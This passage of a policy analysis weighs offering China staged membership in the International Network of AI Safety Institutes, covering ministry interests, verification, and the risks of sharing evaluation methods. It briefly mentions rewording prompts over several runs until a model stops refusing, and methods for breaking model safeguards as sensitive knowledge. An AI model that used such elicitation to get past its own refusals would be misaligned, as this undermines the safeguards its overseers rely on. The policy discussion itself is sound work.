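The foreign ministry would probably be the most interested in recognition. It published the 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan, and it could present a seat as a diplomatic success.

Industry regulators want standards that Chinese firms can meet and use to sell abroad. Officials from the industry, commerce and market-regulation ministries attended the April meeting on foreign markets, and SESEC lists no one from the foreign ministry. Regulators also protect their own authority. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment reported that ministries and local standards bureaus fiercely resisted recommendations from China Standards 2035, a government research project, because they expected to lose power over standards. Officials who fought a domestic plan for that reason might also object to a foreign testing method that competed with their own.

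Chinese companies want computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. They would also have bought more H200s if the government had let them. So Beijing's refusal of American chips reflects the state's worries about dependence and is little evidence of what Chinese developers would accept. These companies would bear much of the burden of a safety commitment, such as giving outsiders access to their models, and would want something useful in return.

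Scientists would gain most directly from a seat in the network, since they would attend the meetings and run the joint tests. Those at CnAISDA's founding institutions might also welcome the safety commitments. But they also need computing power. A Chinese university with military links bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show*. BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founders, led the drafting of several of the chip and computing standards that experts reviewed in April, so safety researchers and industrial planners are not sharply separated.

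These differences weaken the seat as an inducement. The foreign ministry and the scientists would get most of the benefit, while companies and their regulators would bear most of the burden. China's top leaders can overrule the losers, but they would need a reason to. Tariff cuts or looser export controls on memory chips would at least reward some of the companies and ministries that had to change what they did.

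### How far the claim holds

China almost certainly wants a larger part in writing AI rules. A seat in the International Network would likely be worth more to Beijing than permission to import more H200s, because Beijing has used little of the permission it already has.

In general, rule-writing seats are probably not worth more to Beijing than material benefits. Beijing is unlikely to concede as much for a place in the safety-institute network as it would for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory or large tariff cuts. It has repeatedly asked for such benefits and threatened retaliation over restrictions, while its interest in the network has to be inferred from speeches and from its work in other organisations. This is less certain for influence over standards that foreign regulators use, because that influence can itself bring in money.

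A seat could still be a useful inducement even if it is worth no more to China than memory chips. Washington might also accept a smaller commitment in return for a seat than for the chips.

This judgement would have to change if Beijing gave up a material benefit to get a seat. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Chinese negotiators asked for a place in the International Network and accepted smaller tariff cuts in exchange, that would be better evidence for the claim than any of the speeches.

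## What an offer of membership could ask for and what it would risk

An offer can carry conditions only if the government making it can withhold the benefit. No single government can withhold China's membership in ISO, the IEC or the ITU. The members of the International Network control who joins it and have never written down what membership includes, so they could divide membership into parts and give China one part at a time.

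### Three kinds of member

IAPS proposed dividing membership in this way shortly before the network's first meeting in November 2024.

| Kind of member | Who would qualify | What they could do | Where China might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the network shares | Not proposed |
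| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, or that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, use some shared resources and follow some decisions without a vote | The Chinese government |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects | Chinese institutions or individual scientists |

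China already does a lot of work on AI safety, but it would be an associate rather than a core member because of its rivalry with core members. Britain took a similar approach at Bletchley, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not all. If members could not accept the Chinese government even on these terms, IAPS suggested admitting particular institutions as observers. Its candidates included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a widely used evaluation platform, and CAICT, which runs its own tests but is closer to the state because it is part of the industry ministry.

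IAPS set no conditions for China, but it suggested that AI companies might have to comply with the voluntary safety commitments made at the White House and in Seoul before becoming observers. This would give companies a reason to make and keep such commitments, and the same reasoning could apply to a Chinese institute. IAPS also recommended trying out new participants on short projects, because any trouble would end with the project.

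### A staged offer, as an illustration

No government has proposed the offer below. It illustrates how the members could give China small parts of membership in return for specific commitments, starting with a test of models that anyone can download.

| Stage | What China gains | What China gives | How members see compliance | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test, six months | Observer status, a part in writing the Mandarin tasks and a credit in the report | Published safety test results for three leading open Chinese models, and a named contact | They rerun the tests and send the contact a trial question | No invitation to the next test |
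| Working group, one year | Early drafts of guidance and the right to comment, but no vote | Permission for foreign evaluators to repeat one Chinese safety test on an unreleased model | The evaluators report whether they got the agreed access | The place lapses |
| Full membership, three years | A vote and the chance to lead exercises | Dangerous-capability tests of every leading Chinese model before release, with a summary for members | They check that each newly released model has a summary | Suspension, and no renewal |

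The network's 2024 pilot shows what the joint test might look like. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes held weekly calls while they tested an open Llama model on school mathematics and reading. Each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that they could discuss how these affected the results. A researcher from Shanghai could join similar calls, run the same tests and learn how experienced evaluators settle disagreements. Tests of school subjects would reveal little of use to a weapons programme.

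In return, the members should ask for something China does not already do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of 18 models, so asking for more of these would gain them little. A better request would be results for named Chinese models on the national safety benchmark that Chen described. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute, is a good guide to what each report should contain: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest.

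Asking for a named contact would be a meaningful request, because China does not have an obvious one. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described CnAISDA at its launch as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Public statements also do not say who would staff the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

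The members would also need to decide in advance what counts as a breach. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory reports that a model refused 90 percent of harmful requests, and Singapore's institute repeats the test and gets 70 percent. The laboratory may have been dishonest, but there are innocent explanations. When Seah and colleagues had two models attempt 79 hacking tasks several times each, on about half the tasks both models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. One model also did worse when the evaluators allowed more randomness. Requiring matching numbers would therefore be a mistake. The members could instead require the laboratory to hand over its settings and a full record of the model's answers, which is easy to check.

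Small stages ease the delivery problem, because neither side has to trust the other with much at once. But China would get much of the recognition in the first stage, the joint test, when it had given up the least, and might then lose interest. The members could keep that stage quiet by crediting China in the report without holding a ceremony, although that would make it less attractive to Beijing. Even if China stopped there, the members would have some published results and a Chinese contact.

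Each membership in this example expires unless the members renew it, whereas WTO membership has no end date. If the network decided by consensus, China might be able to veto its own suspension, but with a fixed term it would need the other members' agreement to stay.

Full membership would be much harder to police than the joint test. Members could see which models Chinese companies had released but would have no reliable way to detect a powerful model that a company used only internally.

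### Dangerous knowledge

The methods that bring out a model's dangerous abilities in a test can also help someone misuse it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give a harmless example. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival can also use a test's score to see whether an attempt to build a dangerous system is making progress.

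One paper compared four areas of research by whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. Verification and shared protocols seemed less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Shared protocols include safety frameworks and a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little.

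Even verification has risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also cite a Cold War precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

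This ranking is awkward for the International Network, because evaluation is its main work. But some evaluations are much less sensitive than others. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in cooperating on tests for false or biased content, or on the problem of models scoring well because the test questions were in their training data.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the institutes' information in a similar way:

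- **Share by default:** evaluation standards, testing software, incident definitions and lessons about running an institute
- **Decide case by case:** detailed testing methods, unfinished research and forecasts of what models will be able to do
- **Keep to trusted allies, if anyone:** test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies

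Thurnherr was writing about a network that did not include China. A cautious member would probably move some of the case-by-case information into the restricted group if a Chinese institute joined.

Some of the knowledge that worries critics is already public. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance published under the network's new initials, recommends elicitation experiments, which try to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator might reword a prompt over several runs until the model stops refusing. The guidance does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and it leaves detailed advice on agents to other documents. China would learn more from a seat if members discussed these subjects, but some of those discussions would also be the most dangerous to share.

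Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for the United States and China, since neither wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons. Cybersecurity looks harder because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues, however, count testing models for these weapons risks among the work most likely to expose secrets. Both points can be right, because the two governments could agree that developers should test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and agree on what developers should do if it does, without exchanging the test questions.

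Security concerns are therefore a weak reason to refuse a joint test of open models on harmless subjects, but a strong reason not to give a Chinese institute everything the British and American institutes know.

### Less sharing among the others

Chinese membership could also make the existing members share less with each other. ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and developers, and lists the network's members among the bodies that might receive methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Members would probably stop treating each other as default recipients of such methods if one of them were Chinese.

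The greater loss might be information from companies. American developers let their government's institute test their models under voluntary agreements, and Thurnherr warns that companies could withhold information if an institute shared it too widely. If OpenAI or Anthropic shared less because China was a member, the American institute might learn less about the most capable models in the world, and a few extra test reports from China would not make up for that.

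One answer is to keep sensitive work in a smaller group. IAPS recommended this even for a network without China, suggesting that institutes might share national security tests only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them. But China would notice that the important conversations were happening elsewhere, and so might some existing members outside the smaller group.

The joint test largely avoids this problem because it uses public models and needs no company's secrets, but full membership does not. As long as the institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access, the members might be wise either never to offer China full membership (the last stage of the illustration) or to redefine it so that it carries no right to confidential results.

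### Standing without better conduct

China might also enjoy the status of a seat without changing its behavior. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, lost its main source of leverage over China by admitting it. Existing members can reduce this risk by requiring commitments before each new benefit and by offering seats that expire.

A Chinese institute could publish excellent tests of three models while developers released a fourth with hardly any testing. In return for offering membership, the existing members would have gained transparency about three models. That has some value, but they should not present it as evidence that Chinese AI had become safe. If they did, China's membership could do harm by reassuring governments that bought the fourth model.

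### Conditions as containment

Beijing may see the offer as an attempt to hold China back. Ten governments, several of which restrict China's access to chips, would be asking it to open its models to foreigners in return for a junior place. Elmgren and Guest noted that some people already saw the institutes as an Anglo invention. China could also find observer status insulting. In China Daily, Li and Li described it as a country that now helps to make international rules instead of just following them.

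Elsewhere, China also gets more dignified terms than observer status. In July 2026 a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai became a founding member of a UN-backed network for building AI skills. At the launch, a Chinese diplomat said that governing AI within the UN should ensure "equal participation" for all countries, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

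Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they need access to AI systems to assess the systems' safety properly. In Washington, this can sound like a request for American technology. An American request to test unreleased Chinese models could raise a similar suspicion in Beijing.

The members could make the conditions less offensive by applying them to everyone. Each institute in the joint test, including the British and American ones, would publish its results and name a contact, and any other newcomer, such as India, would face the same terms. The members could call the Chinese institute a "project partner" and ask Beijing privately whether it would accept before announcing anything, which would spare China the public refusal it may fear.

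Equal terms would be inconvenient for Washington, though. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told their institute to stop publishing evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Asia Society. The United States could hardly demand published results from China during such a pause. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). The US government might therefore reject reciprocal terms before offering them to China.

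### Who could deliver the offer

American policy discourages an offer. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, tells the State and Commerce Departments to use their position in diplomatic and standards bodies to counter Chinese influence in international governance. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, so the officials best placed to sponsor a Chinese seat would find it hard to justify under their instructions. They could argue that an observer has little influence and that the United States would learn about Chinese models. That argument is reasonable for including China in a joint test, but it would be difficult to extend to giving China a vote.

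An offer to CnAISDA would also face a legal obstacle, because the Commerce Department added BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founders, to its Entity List in March 2025. The listing does not stop American evaluators from talking to BAAI's researchers or using the same published test. But they might need a licence to send BAAI unpublished testing software, and the exemption for standards work would not necessarily cover a joint test. The members could invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone, but an invitation to CnAISDA as a whole would include BAAI.

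The United States would also need the other members' consent. Without published rules on admission, one determined government could probably keep China out, even if Britain, as coordinator, raised the idea.

A single member might be able to arrange the joint test without settling the question of membership. Singapore led two of the network's exercises and has worked with a Chinese laboratory before, so it could invite one to join a test it runs. The United States did not join the last exercise, so such a test could go ahead without it. Other members might still withdraw, and the United States might object to the use of the network's name.

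Neither the United States nor China has an institution that can easily make and keep these promises. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The American institute has the most expertise in testing but no regulatory power, and its position within the government is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the institute's new head after four days. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has few people to spare for AI.

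In China, the internet regulator could make the commitment while a laboratory such as Shanghai's did the testing. The regulator has leverage over developers because they need its clearance to offer generative AI services to the public. Asia Society thinks the dialogue with Washington might push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. That would give foreign institutes a much better partner than they have now.

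Promises also have to survive changes of government. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and security officials staffed it, without institutions that had both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. The three stages in the illustration would take four and a half years, longer than an American presidential term. The joint test would take six months, so the officials who promised it could probably still be in office when it ended.
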